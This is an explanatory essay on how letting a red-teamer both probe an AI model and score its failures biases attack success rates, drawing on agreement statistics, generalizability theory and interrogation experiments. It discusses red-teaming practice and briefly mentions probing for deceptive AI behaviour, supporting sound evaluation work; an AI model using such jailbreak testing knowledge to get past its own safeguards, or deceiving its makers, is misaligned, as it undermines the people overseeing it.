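# Biases from letting the person who probes an AI model also score it

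## How probing and scoring come to be done by the same person

Red teaming an AI model means testing it by trying to make it misbehave. People or other models talk with the model and look for wrong or harmful behaviour, which is roughly how *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) defines the practice for language models. AI companies do this before releasing a model, and often again afterwards.

In a test of this kind, a prober (the person or model that writes the test inputs) talks with the model being tested, producing a transcript. A scorer (the person or model that decides whether, or how badly, the tested model failed) then judges the transcript against some criterion. Finally, someone combines the scores, usually into an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of test goals, that the scorer counted as having made the model fail. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026),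 in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found such a rate in 66.

The rate depends heavily on whether it counts attempts or goals. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published rates generally count goals. A tester may try hundreds of times for a goal such as "get a guide to building a phishing site", and one success is enough to count the goal as achieved. If each try has a 1% chance of success, 392 tries (the number in one comparison they examine) have a 98% chance of producing at least one success.

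The same paper writes the scorer as a function, J, which takes a request and a reply and returns 1 or 0. J can be a human panel, a keyword matcher or another model. The notation also allows J to be the person who wrote the request. A test has combined roles when the prober also scores the conversation, and separated roles when someone else scores it.

### One exchange, two scores

Wan and colleagues open with a harmless example. A tester asks a model to write fake news, and the model writes a headline about a Tesla that runs on pizza, plainly a joke, with a note that the story is false. The scorer has a lot of room to decide whether the attack succeeded.

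A keyword matcher counts a success because the reply contains no refusal. A human reader may well decide that the headline could not plausibly hurt anyone. The first verdict is about whether the model did what was requested, and the second is about whether the output could cause harm. Wan and colleagues' written criterion for their own labels depends on the request. For weapons or hacking, a reply with steps toward the goal counts as a success even if the steps would not work, but fake news has to be capable of doing harm. By that rule, the pizza car headline is a failed attack. A prober who has just spent ten minutes coaxing it out of the model could reasonably call it a success, because they asked for fake news and got some.

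Cases like this are rare in a typical batch, but they strongly affect the result. Wan and colleagues ran eight automated scorers over the same 1,040 replies from two models. All eight rejected 918 of the replies and accepted 10, so they disagreed only on the remaining 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that a human labeller had marked as successes. Depending on the scorer and the model, the attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. A scorer who leans slightly one way on the doubtful replies can therefore shift the whole rate.

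### Five routes to a distorted result

Steering is probing in a way that makes the expected behaviour more likely. Suppose the prober already believes that the model will write misinformation. After the pizza headline, they ask for something in the style of a news agency, without the disclaimer. A prober without that belief might have stopped or changed the subject. The extra request changes the transcript, which may now contain a real failure. Adversarial testing consists largely of such requests, so steering is not a fault in itself. It misleads when a reader takes the resulting failure rate as the rate in ordinary use, or when the prober has pushed one of two models harder because they expected it to fail more often.

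The other four routes leave the model's behaviour alone and change only the score.

Anchoring pulls a score toward an earlier number, prediction or first impression. Suppose the prober wrote down beforehand that this attack would probably earn a 4 on a scale from 0 to 4. They recognize that the headline is a joke and lower the score, but only to 2, where a fresh reader would have given 0. Self-confirmation instead affects how the prober interprets the evidence, leading them to take ambiguous evidence as support for what they already believed. They see the disclaimer as boilerplate and the pizza as a thin disguise for compliance.

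A stake in the result is a simpler cause of bias. A prober who gains something if the attack counts, such as money or a publishable finding, may record a success despite knowing the headline is a joke, or may not look hard for reasons against it. Divided attention can cause errors even without a belief or a motive. A prober who is already composing the next message may miss the model's disclaimer that the story is false. These errors can go in either direction, since a busy prober can just as easily miss a harmful paragraph at the end of a long, polite answer.

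One way to tell these apart is re-scoring, in which another person scores the same transcript. The cleanest version is blind scoring, where the second scorer does not know the prober's expectation, the prober's verdict or the model's identity. The two scores could differ because of any of the four scoring routes, but also because the scorers have different ideas of harm or because the prober knew something the second scorer didn't. Re-scoring cannot reveal steering, because both people are reading the steered conversation. Detecting steering requires re-probing, in which another prober runs a new conversation with the same model.

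In practice, scoring and steering overlap a little. A prober who misreads the pizza headline as a near-success will keep pushing in that direction, so the scoring error affects what the model does next.

Psychologists have drawn much the same distinction for decades. In *A Hypothesis-Confirming Bias in Labeling Effects*, Darley and Gross (1983) separate two ways an expectation about a person can seem to be confirmed: the observer's conduct draws out the expected behaviour, or the observer interprets unchanged behaviour to fit. To isolate the second, they had about seventy Princeton students assess a nine-year-old girl, Hannah. Some saw film of her in a well-off suburb, and others in a run-down urban neighbourhood. Half of each group then watched the same 12-minute tape of Hannah answering 25 test problems. The experimenters had scripted her performance to be inconsistent, with right and wrong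 answers on both easy and hard questions.

Students who saw only Hannah's neighbourhood rated her close to her grade level, whether the neighbourhood was well-off or poor. Students who also saw her take the test rated her well above grade level if they had seen the well-off neighbourhood and below it if they had seen the poor one, and both groups cited the test as their evidence. None of the students had spoken to Hannah, so they could not have produced the gap by steering her. The gap appeared only when students had evidence to interpret, which should concern anyone who scores transcripts. However, the students were untrained raters watching one staged tape, so the experiment is better evidence that self-confirmation happens than of how large it would be under a strict written criterion.

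### Why the roles stay together

Cost is much of the reason the same person probes a model and scores it. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets. One called human evaluators "really hard to recruit". Another had helped run a competition that produced more than 2 million chats, far too many for hired readers.

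Separating the roles adds a lot of reading. In *STAR*, a Google DeepMind framework for red teaming, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) collected 8,360 conversations that averaged about 16 turns. Two annotators rated each one, and a third person arbitrated when their ratings were at least two steps apart on a four-point scale. This required at least 16,720 extra readings, whereas a prober has already read the conversation and can score it in seconds. The project didn't need two separate workforces, since many of the 313 participants both probed and annotated, though nobody saw the same conversation twice. Even in STAR, the prober recorded a first verdict before the annotators began.

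The prober may also do the scoring because they know things another scorer doesn't. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early Anthropic project that asked each crowdworker to write a short description of the planned attack before starting. An outside reader who never sees that description has to guess what the prober was trying to do. A chemist who knows enough to ask a dangerous question may also be the only person on the project who can tell whether the answer would work. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes outside specialists who both write prompts and evaluate the outputs, recording a risk level with notes on how they chose it.

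This argument holds well when the prober is an expert and less well otherwise. Ganguli and colleagues admit that they did not know whether their crowdworkers could judge, say, bomb-making instructions. What a prober knows in advance can also mislead. Ahmad and colleagues recommend giving testers starting hypotheses, which they say "can anchor the findings". They mean this as a benefit, since a hypothesis gives the testing a clear rationale, but anchoring could also bias the findings toward the hypothesis.

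The hardest reason to get around is that probers need feedback: they have to judge each reply to choose a sensible next message. In the Anthropic project, the model produced two replies at every turn and the crowdworker picked the more harmful one, which gave them two chances per turn to catch a failure. Since workers were already judging replies throughout, rating their own attack at the end took little extra work. Automated attackers also need this feedback, and in some tests a single model both attacks and judges. But the need for feedback only justifies judging during the conversation, and someone else can still supply the score that goes into the results.

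Pay can create a stake that has little to do with success. The Anthropic project paid most workers per set of five completed conversations, which rewarded speed, and some responded with fill-in-the-blank attacks, asking for an insulting term for one group after another. Weidinger and colleagues paid for time instead, so that nobody had a reason to rush.

### Measuring how far two scorers agree

Most of the evidence on combined roles comes from comparing two sets of scores, and four statistics do nearly all of the work.

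Percentage agreement is the share of items that two scorers put in the same category. It is easy to understand, but it can greatly overstate how well the scorers agree when one category is rare. In Wan and colleagues' data, the human labeller found 48 successes among the 1,040 replies. OpenAI Moderation, an automated safety classifier, missed 35 of those and flagged 45 replies that the human had passed, yet the two still agreed on about 92% of replies.

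| | Classifier: success | Classifier: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: success | 13 | 35 | 48 |
| Human: failure | 45 | 947 | 992 |
| Total | 58 | 982 | 1,040 |

The two agree on 13 + 947 = 960 replies, or 92.3%. A scorer who said "failure" every time, without reading anything, would agree with the human more often, on 95.4%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Even observers who classify at random will agree on some cases, as *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* explains, so kappa asks how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two scorers achieved:

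κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here the human labels 4.6% of replies "success" and the classifier labels 5.6%. Two unrelated scorers using "success" at those rates would agree on 90.3% of replies, nearly always on "failure". So κ = (0.923 − 0.903) / (1 − 0.903) ≈ 0.21. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The scorer who labels every reply "failure" gets exactly 0.

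Researchers often label kappa values using a scheme by Landis and Koch, in which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, an orthopaedic study that uses these cut-offs, acknowledges that they are arbitrary. Kappa also doesn't show which scorer is right or which is harsher. For comparing a prober with an outsider, the totals in the margins of the table are as informative as kappa.

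Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to three or more scorers. It takes the share of scorer pairs who agree on each item, averages over the items, and corrects for chance using how often each category is used overall. Ganguli and colleagues used it on transcripts that had four ratings each, one from the prober and three from later reviewers. The ordinary form ignores the order of the categories, so scores of 3 and 4 count as the same amount of disagreement as scores of 0 and 4.

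The usual measure of agreement for numerical scores is the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the things scored. Its "absolute agreement" version falls when one scorer is uniformly more generous than another, while its "consistency" version is unaffected. If a prober scores three conversations 2, 3 and 4, and an outsider scores them 1, 2 and 3, consistency is a perfect 1 but absolute agreement is only 0.67. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, treat a consistency value above the absolute one as a sign of systematic bias, which one would expect if probers reliably overrate their own attacks. Such a shift may matter little if the aim is only to rank conversations, but if a project counts scores of 3 or more as successes, the prober reports two successes and the outsider reports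 one.

### What other fields can contribute

Other fields faced this problem before AI testing did. Medical schools examine students with standardized patients, people who portray a medical case the same way for each student and often score the student too. Clinicians interview patients and then rate the symptoms they have just asked about. Examiners in speaking tests hold the conversation and give the grade. Researchers in all three fields have had second scorers rate the same encounters, so the two sets of scores can be compared directly.

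However, a red teamer succeeds when the model fails, whereas an examiner normally doesn't want a candidate to fail and, after ten friendly minutes, may hope the candidate passes. Findings about divided attention and anchoring in examiners should carry over to red teaming fairly well, since neither depends on wanting a particular outcome. Findings about a stake in the result carry over much less safely, and the bias could even reverse direction.

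People are also harder to re-probe than models. A patient remembers the first interview, and a candidate has had practice by the second test. A tester can usually restart a model with no trace of the earlier conversation, as many times as the budget allows.

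## What measurement theory says a prober's own score can show

Suppose a tester probes a model, scores the conversations and reports that the model failed in 39% of them. That figure depends on the model, how hard the tester pushed and how readily they counted a reply as a failure. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed from the 1960s for educational tests, can be used to estimate how much each of these contributes. It also shows when the data are not enough to separate the contributions, which is usually the case when the same person both probes and scores.

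### Splitting a score into its sources

The theory treats each score as a sum of effects. The usual example is a writing exam. *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), a set of teaching slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), describes one in which 100 people each answer four essay prompts and two raters mark every essay. An essay may get a high mark because the writer is good, the prompt is easy or the rater is generous, or because of a particular combination, such as a writer who knows a lot about one prompt's subject.

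In red teaming, the model takes the writer's place and the prober takes the place of the essay prompt:

score = average + model effect + prober effect + scorer effect + interactions

Here the score could be the failure rate that one prober and one scorer report for one model. The prober effect is how much a prober's conversations raise or lower that rate, whichever model they talk to. The scorer effect is how readily the scorer counts doubtful replies as successful attacks. The interactions are effects of particular pairings, such as a prober who is unusually good at breaking one model, and the last interaction also includes chance variation.

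Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. If a project picks its models, probers and scorers independently, the variance of the scores is the sum of the variances of their effects. Estimating each effect's variance requires several probers to test every model and several scorers to score every transcript.

When the same person probes a model and scores it, the prober and scorer always change together. Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls such factors "completely confounded". The data then contain only the sum of their effects. If a tester reports a failure rate 10 points above their colleagues' average, they may push the model harder, count responses as failures more readily, or both. Their probing may even raise the rate by 20 points while their scoring lowers it by 10.

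Leaving aside the prober–scorer interaction, which gets mixed in too, the variance of the sum is:

var(prober + scorer) = var(prober) + var(scorer) + 2cov(prober, scorer)

The covariance, cov, is positive if people who push hard also tend to score leniently, as one would expect if a single belief about the model drives both. If the prober and scorer effects each have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 4 points, each variance is 16. When a project assigns the roles at random, the covariance is zero, the total variance is 32, and the standard deviation is 5.7 points. If one person does both jobs and the effects correlate at 0.5, the total variance is 48 and the standard deviation is 6.9. A correlation of −0.5 would reduce the standard deviation to 4, so a team whose hardest pushers were also its strictest scorers would look consistent even though its members probed and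 scored differently.

More data doesn't help separate confounded factors. Fifty testers who all score their own conversations give a more precise estimate of the sum of the factors' effects, but no information about each effect. Brennan describes confounding as a structural problem that neither larger samples nor replication fixes. A side study that varies the factors separately does help, and it may be much smaller than the main study.

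If the same tester probes and scores both models in a comparison, their general pushiness and leniency affect both models' rates and roughly cancel in the difference. But a tester who believes that model A is the unsafe one may push A harder and read its replies less charitably, and those effects don't cancel.

### Why agreement between scorers is not enough

Close agreement between two people scoring the same transcripts does not alone show that a project's failure rates are reliable. Brennan criticizes the same inference in essay testing, where a testing organization claims its scores are reliable because two raters agree closely on a single essay. The raters agree partly because both are judging how well each person did on that one prompt.

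Figures for a performance test in Brennan's *Generalizability Theory and Performance Assessment* show that scores can agree much more closely between raters than between tasks. The variance was 0.298 for differences between examinees, 0.493 for differences in how particular examinees did on particular tasks, and only 0.003 for differences in raters' overall severity. The full set of variances implies a correlation of about 0.84 between two raters scoring the same task and about 0.32 between scores on two different tasks.

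A transcript is like one examinee's attempt at one task. High agreement among scorers shows that they read that conversation alike, but not whether another prober would have had a similar one. *Interrater Reliability of Standardized Actors Versus Nonactors in a Simulation Based Assessment* (Dickter, Stielstra and Lineberry, 2015) reports a study in which twelve observers each scored recordings of the same 21 health students consulting with actors. Differences in the observers' overall severity accounted for none of the variance in scores among the six who were themselves actors in the simulation, and 1.3% among the other six. But each student went through the simulation only once, so the study couldn't show how much a different actor would have changed the student's score.

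### How large the two effects are in red teaming

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) came close to the full design. Seven models each probed the same target, Kimi, and the same seven also served as scorers, giving 49 pairs of prober and scorer. The choice of prober accounted for 73.9% of the variation in failure rates, the choice of scorer for 5.6%, and the pairing for the remaining 20.5%.

Those shares depend heavily on one prober, GPT. Failure rates averaged 58% when GPT probed and between 13% and 26% for the other six probers. Without GPT's row, the shares calculated from the published table are about 40% for the prober, 22% for the scorer and 38% for the pairing. Even with GPT as the prober, the failure rate ranged from 28% when Claude scored to 77% when Gemini scored. Zhang and colleagues ran each combination only once, so the share for the pairing includes random variation. The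 scorer's verdicts also guided the next probe, so changing the scorer changed the conversations as well as the scores.

The seven runs in which one model both probed and scored averaged 23%, compared with 25% for the other 42. So combining the roles did not raise the average rate here, but seven single runs are weak evidence, and opposite effects in different models could have cancelled out in the average.

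The scorer matters more in some other settings. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that one or two factors usually produced most of the variance in its applications, and that the choice of judge was most often among them. Those applications are evaluation pipelines with a set of items and prompt wordings, so a prober can influence the results less than in an adaptive attack.

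Some of what looks like a prober effect may come from the prober's instructions. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) kept the attacking model and the scorer fixed and varied the instructions across 22,500 attacks on five models. A typical change in the kind of harm named in the instructions multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, close to the 1.31 for a typical change of target model. Instructions with worked examples had a success rate of 21.7%, against 14.4% for those without, although the templates with examples also differed in other ways. A project that briefs its testers differently for two models may therefore find a difference caused by the briefings.

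### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Let p be the share of conversations in which the prober gets a real failure. The scorer correctly identifies some share of those failures, the sensitivity (Se), and wrongly flags some share of the remaining conversations, the false-positive rate (f). Then:

reported rate = p·Se + (1 − p)·f

A neutral prober gets real failures in 20% of conversations. A neutral scorer catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, so the reported rate is 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 22%.

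Suppose a prober expects the model to fail, pushes harder, and gets real failures in 30% of conversations. They also score their own work leniently, correctly flagging 95% of the real failures but wrongly flagging 15% of the other conversations. They report a failure rate of 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.15 = 39%.

| | Neutral scorer | Lenient scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prober | 22% | 31% |
| Expectant prober | 30.5% | 39% |

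If a neutral scorer re-scores the expectant prober's transcripts, the rate falls from 39% to 30.5%. This removes 8.5 points of the 17-point excess, or half. The other half comes from how the prober steered the conversations. The even split comes from the numbers chosen, and with weaker steering, re-scoring would remove a larger share of the excess.

The re-scored figure of 30.5% is close to the true rate of 30% for those conversations. It is a good estimate of how often the model fails when this person probes it, but a poor estimate of how often it fails with a neutral prober. Estimating the second rate requires probing the model again.

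Without re-scoring, even the first question has no clear answer, because different situations can produce the same 39%. A prober who gets real failures in 40% of conversations and scores the conversations neutrally reports 39%. So does a prober who gets real failures in only 20%, catches 95% of them and wrongly flags a quarter of the other conversations. The first prober got real failures twice as often as the neutral prober, and the second got them no more often. A project that double-scores a sample of transcripts can estimate Se and f and correct the rate for scoring errors, but the corrected rate will still include the effect of steering.

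### Stopping at the first success

Red teamers often keep trying until something works and then move on to the next goal, which turns a small error rate per attempt into a large one per goal. Suppose no attempt really succeeds, but the prober wrongly scores 5% of them as successes. If the errors are independent and the prober makes up to ten attempts per goal, they would report success on about 40% of goals (1 − 0.95^10).

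Stopping at the first apparent failure also skews the effect of scoring errors. A prober who overlooks a real failure tries again and may catch the next one, but a prober who wrongly sees a failure stops looking. Someone equally prone to both mistakes could therefore still report too high a failure rate.

The 40% figure assumes that errors are independent, and it could be too high or too low if they aren't. If the prober always misreads the same kind of reply, the false successes will cluster on a few goals and the overall figure will be lower. But if a misreading shapes the prober's next message, the chance of a false success may rise with each attempt.

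Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how much repeated sampling can inflate a lax scorer's success count. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an open model from Meta, without using any attack, and sampled 100 replies to each. A keyword matcher found at least one success for every request. A model that scored the replies for specificity and convincingness found at least one for 25 of the requests. Some of the replies were incoherent or unrelated to the request. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels for the individual replies, so even the 25 may include false successes.

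Re-scoring afterwards only partly fixes this. If the prober stopped after a false success on the third attempt, a reviewer can reject that success but can't know whether the seventh attempt would have worked. If the project then records the goal as a failed attack, its reported success rate may be lower than a full ten-attempt test would give. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges against 6,642 human-checked labels, recommends collecting several apparent successes for each goal. This helps considerably if the errors are independent. With a 5% error rate and ten attempts, the chance of two or more false successes is about 9%.

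### Re-scoring only the successes

Reviewers are expensive, so a project may ask them to check only the conversations that the prober marked as successes. Checking only those conversations will make almost any prober look lenient.

Under the neutral figures from the worked example, 200 of 1,000 conversations are real failures. The prober correctly flags 180 of them and wrongly flags 40 other conversations, for a total of 220. A second scorer, equally accurate and equally strict, then reads those 220. If the two make their errors independently, the second scorer also flags 162 of the real failures and 2 of the false ones. That overturns 56 of the prober's 220 successes, about a quarter, which makes it look as though the prober exaggerated. But if the second scorer had also read the 780 conversations the prober passed, they would have flagged 56 of those, and both scorers' totals would have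 been 220.

Regression to the mean can make a prober's scores look biased when they aren't. An extreme score is usually partly deserved and partly luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next scorer. Suppose that a prober and a second scorer are equally strict. Both average 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 4, with the same spread, and their scores correlate at 0.6. On the usual linear assumption, conversations that the prober gave a 4 will average 1.5 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 3 from the second scorer, and those that the prober gave a 0 will average 0.6. Grouping the conversations by the prober's score will therefore make the prober seem to exaggerate serious failures and play down mild ones.

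Researchers can avoid this by drawing the re-scored sample without regard to the prober's verdict, or by sampling the successes and non-successes separately and weighting them back to their true proportions. Depression trials have the same problem when they admit patients based on an interviewer's score.

The same effect can make a new model look safer than it is. Suppose a company collects prompts that succeeded against the old version and replays them on the new one. Some of them succeeded only because the old model happened to give a bad reply, or because the scorer misjudged the reply. The success rate would therefore fall even if the company replayed the prompts on the old version, so it needs to compare the new model's rate with the old model's rate on a replay.

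### When two rates can be compared

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, attack success rates are comparable if they estimate quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and estimate them accurately (measurement validity).

They explain conceptual coherence with a medical trial. If more patients survived two years on a new drug than survived three years on the old one, that wouldn't show the new drug was better. They found much the same flaw in the published comparison, where an attack allowed 392 tries per goal had a success rate of 89%, against 31% for an attack judged on a single reply. In their own test, they sent Llama 2 plain harmful requests 50 times each, at a setting that made its replies highly varied, and at least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 elaborate attacks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, with a different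 judge.

Measurement validity can fail even when two models take the same test. Chouldechova and colleagues apply the formula from the worked example above to two models that each have a true failure rate of 50%. A judge is right about 80% of replies from either model, but its mistakes are more often missed failures for one and false alarms for the other. The expected measured failure rates are therefore 46% and 60%, respectively.

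A prober who scores their own conversations can break both conditions at once. How hard they push changes what the rate measures, so 30% under heavy pressure and 20% under light pressure may both be accurate for the same model. How leniently they score changes how accurate the rate is, and better scoring fixes only this second problem. If one prober handles model A and another handles model B, the gap between the two rates reflects differences in the models, the pressure and the leniency, and no analysis of those scores alone can separate the three.

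### When one failure is enough

A red teamer could object that none of this matters much, because red teaming aims to find failures, not to estimate how common they are. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this for tests that serve as an "existence proof". If a prober spends an hour steering a model until it gives working instructions for a poison, then the model can give those instructions, even if the prober expected that result or was paid to produce it.

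The objection is right about steering, but scoring errors still matter. A prober who mistakes a joke headline for misinformation has not proved that the model writes misinformation. Someone else needs to verify the failure, ideally without knowing the prober's verdict, and for a poison recipe they need to know some chemistry. This is much less work than re-scoring a whole project, since one good transcript is enough. The reviewer should also check how much of the harmful content the prober supplied. If the prober pasted in the recipe and asked the model to tidy it, the transcript shows that the model will format a recipe, which is a different and probably smaller problem.

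A verified failure does not show how often the model fails, or whether it is safer than another model. "Model A wrote a working exploit and model B did not" is a comparison, so it depends on whether the prober tried equally hard with both. A claim that an update fixed a problem because the prober could no longer find it likewise depends on equal effort before and after the update. Finding nothing is especially weak evidence when the search was narrow. Feffer and colleagues point out that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms that participants were never told to look for.

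## Laboratory experiments on questioners who expect a particular answer

Researchers must assign expectations at random to find out whether expecting a failure changes how people probe and score. Psychologists have done this mainly with mock police interrogations, in which the interrogator questions a suspect and then decides whether the suspect is guilty. The same person therefore probes and scores, as is often the case in red teaming.

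### The mock theft

Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky (2003), in *Behavioral Confirmation in the Interrogation Room*, split 104 psychology students into pairs of one suspect and one interrogator. Half of the suspects stole $100 in a staged theft, and the other half did something related but innocent. The experimenters led half of the interrogators to believe that most suspects were guilty, and the other half that most were innocent. They assigned guilt and expectation independently, with 13 pairs for each of the four combinations, so an interrogator's expectation was unrelated to whether their suspect was guilty.

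Interrogators who expected guilt chose more questions that presumed it, used more interrogation techniques and pressed harder for a confession. They also judged more suspects guilty afterwards. Kassin and Gudjonsson's review of the psychology of confessions puts the increase at 23%. If that means percentage points, it is six more guilty verdicts among 26 interrogators. The standard error of a difference between two groups of 26 can be as large as 14 points, so the true effect could be much smaller or much larger.

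Kassin and Gudjonsson report that interrogators who expected guilt pressed hardest when the suspect was innocent, even though listeners found innocent suspects' denials more plausible than those of guilty suspects. The interrogators seem to have taken a plausible denial as a sign of resistance and tried harder. Something similar could easily happen in red teaming if testers keep attacking a model that refuses but stop when a model gives in, so that the safer model faces a harder test.

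In the second phase, 78 other students listened to recordings of four interrogations each, one from each combination. Some heard only the interrogator, some only the suspect, and some both. Nobody told them what the interrogators had expected. *Behavioral confirmation in the interrogation room* reports that the listeners still perceived suspects whose interrogators had expected guilt as more defensive and "somewhat more guilty".

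This is the most important result for anyone who plans to fix combined roles by bringing in an outside scorer. The listeners never held the expectation, but it still affected them through the recording.

Kassin and colleagues attribute the listeners' judgments to a familiar error, in which people explain behaviour by the person's character and make too little allowance for the situation. The listeners heard a defensive suspect and did not allow enough for the interrogator's part in making the suspect defensive. What observers see can affect how much allowance they make. In research on videotaped confessions, viewers judged a confession least coerced when the camera showed only the suspect and most coerced when it showed only the detective. People who read a transcript judged it much as the viewers who saw only the detective did. A scorer who receives only the model's final reply is in the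 position of the viewers who saw only the suspect, and would probably do better with the prober's messages as well.

Hill, Memon and McGeorge (2008), in *Role of Confirmation Bias in Suspect Interviews*, repeated the main findings across three studies with a different staged offence, cheating on a task. In the first, 61 students wrote questions for a suspect, and those who expected guilt wrote more questions that presumed it. In the second, 45 guilty or innocent students answered either guilt-presuming or neutral questions. In the third, 58 listeners rated the recordings, and the guilt-presuming questions made suspects sound guiltier. Innocent suspects who faced such questions even sounded guiltier than guilty suspects who faced them. An assistant who had not written the questions asked them by telephone, so their wording seems to explain much of the effect.

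What suspects say may change less than this suggests. In *I think you did it!*, Portnoy, Hope and colleagues accused 90 innocent people of stealing a wallet from a room where they had just done office tasks. Depending on the group, the interviewer implied that she thought the participant guilty, thought them innocent or had no view. Participants noticed what she implied, but when the researchers checked the alibis against hidden-camera footage, they found no significant difference between the groups in accuracy or number of correct details. With 30 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a medium or larger effect. The interviewer also kept quiet while participants gave their alibis, so she could not react to an answer and press further, which is how red teamers do most of their steering.

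### Loaded questions and diagnostic questions

Kassin and Gudjonsson describe an experiment in which Snyder and Swann (1978) arranged getting-acquainted interviews between pairs of strangers. They led each interviewer to believe that the partner was an introvert or an extravert, and supplied a list of possible questions. Interviewers picked questions that suited the label, asking supposed extraverts how they would liven up a party and supposed introverts whether they had ever felt left out of a group. Neutral observers who heard the answers then judged that the partners fit their labels. An introvert asked how to liven up a party will usually think of an answer, and will sound fairly outgoing while giving it.

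Trope and Bassok replied that people, given the choice, prefer diagnostic questions, meaning questions that different kinds of people would answer differently, and do not seek confirmation for its own sake. On this view, Snyder and Swann's result was due in good part to which questions were on the list.

Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of extraverts and 80% of introverts can describe a way to liven up a party when asked. A listener who starts at even odds and hears such a description should raise the probability of "extravert" only to 53%, because 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53. Now suppose that 80% of extraverts but only 30% of introverts would rather spend Friday evening at a party than at home. Hearing "at a party" should raise the probability to 73%, and hearing "at home" should lower it to 22%. Most people of either type give the expected answer to the first question, so observers go wrong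 when they treat that answer as if it were as informative as an answer to the second.

Much the same applies to prompts. If someone probing a model asks it to play an AI that deceives its makers, an obedient model and a devious one will both do it, so complying is poor evidence that a model is devious.

*The Presumption of Guilt in Suspect Interrogations* (Lidén, Gräns and Juslin, 2018), a study of 60 Swedish police officers, gives some support to Trope and Bassok. Each officer read 12 case summaries and prepared to question the suspects, some of whom the police had apprehended. The officers first wrote six questions per case. Raters who did not know about the apprehensions scored these from 1 (presumes innocence) to 7 (presumes guilt), with 4 as neutral. The average was 5.23 for apprehended suspects and 4.42 for the others. The officers then picked six questions from a list of 12 that paired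 each guilt-presuming question with a neutral one. They chose about two guilt-presuming questions per case whether or not the police had apprehended the suspect (2.16 and 2.12).

When the officers could choose neutral questions from a list, they did so about two times in three, and the apprehension made no difference. Sixty students showed the same pattern. But a list does not reliably prevent the bias, since the interrogators in the mock theft also chose from one and their expectations still affected their choices. Lidén and colleagues' participants had also just written their own questions, which may have affected what they picked. The researchers ran a third experiment to address this, and concluded that preset questions have "some potential" to reduce the bias. The bias appeared most clearly when people wrote their own questions, and red teamers usually write their own prompts.

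### Pressure and false confessions

A later experiment gave interrogators much more freedom. Eight men trained for about five weeks in 15 interrogation techniques and then questioned 210 students about cheating on a problem-solving task. Half of the students had cheated, because an assistant posing as another participant had persuaded them to share an answer. Before each interrogation, a lab manager told the interrogator that video of the task suggested cheating, that it didn't, or that nobody had watched it. The interrogators didn't know which students had really cheated.

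About 89% of the guilty students and 29% of the innocent ones signed a confession. Interrogators who expected guilt used more pressure tactics on innocent students, but not on guilty ones. They were also more likely to judge an innocent student guilty, while their verdicts on guilty students hardly depended on what the lab manager had said. The expectation therefore raised the false-positive rate but barely changed sensitivity. If the same holds for AI testing, a prober who expects failure will inflate the failure rate of a sound model more than that of a bad one, making the two look more alike than they are.

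The evidence that expectation produces false confessions is weaker. The direct effect of expectation on false confessions fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.08). The researchers also linked expectation to more pressure, and more pressure to confession, but the second link is only a correlation. Interrogators chose their tactics as they went, and some may have applied more pressure because a student was already wavering. Hill and colleagues, who did assign the questions, found no link between guilt-presuming questions and confessions, but with 45 suspects they could easily have missed one.

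Evidence from outside these experiments does suggest that the style of questioning matters. Schell-Leugers et al. (2026) cite a meta-analysis in which both accusatory and information-gathering interviews produced more true confessions than direct questioning, but the accusatory methods carried a much higher risk of false confessions.

Strong prior beliefs are also common in real police work. Portnoy and colleagues cite a study of 1,067 British interviews in which officers were certain of the suspect's guilt beforehand in 73% of cases. *Indicators of Confirmation Bias in the Investigative Interview with Suspects* (Adams-Quackenbush, 2018) analysed the language of two small sets of real interviews, one of nine interviews and one of six from a single murder case. Accusations and insinuations were the most consistent signs that an interviewer presumed guilt, and suspects responded with denial,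 defensiveness and less cooperation. Nobody assigned beliefs at random in those interviews, so an interviewer may have become accusatory because the suspect was already uncooperative. The interviews still suggest that pressure can make people say less as well as give in.

### Sticking to one's own earlier decision

Lidén and colleagues also tested for something close to anchoring. Officers decided whether to apprehend the suspect in four of the 12 cases, learned a colleague's decision in another four, and learned a prosecutor's in the remaining four. At the end of each case, they read the suspect's statement, which was a denial in ten cases and a confession in two, and rated its trustworthiness from 1 to 7. No interrogation took place, so the officers could not have influenced the statement.

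| Who decided | Officers: apprehended | Officers: not apprehended | Students: apprehended | Students: not apprehended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | 2.83 | 3.66 | 2.76 | 3.78 |
| A colleague | 3.22 | 3.30 | 3.26 | 3.52 |
| A prosecutor | 3.22 | 2.96 | 2.90 | 3.39 |

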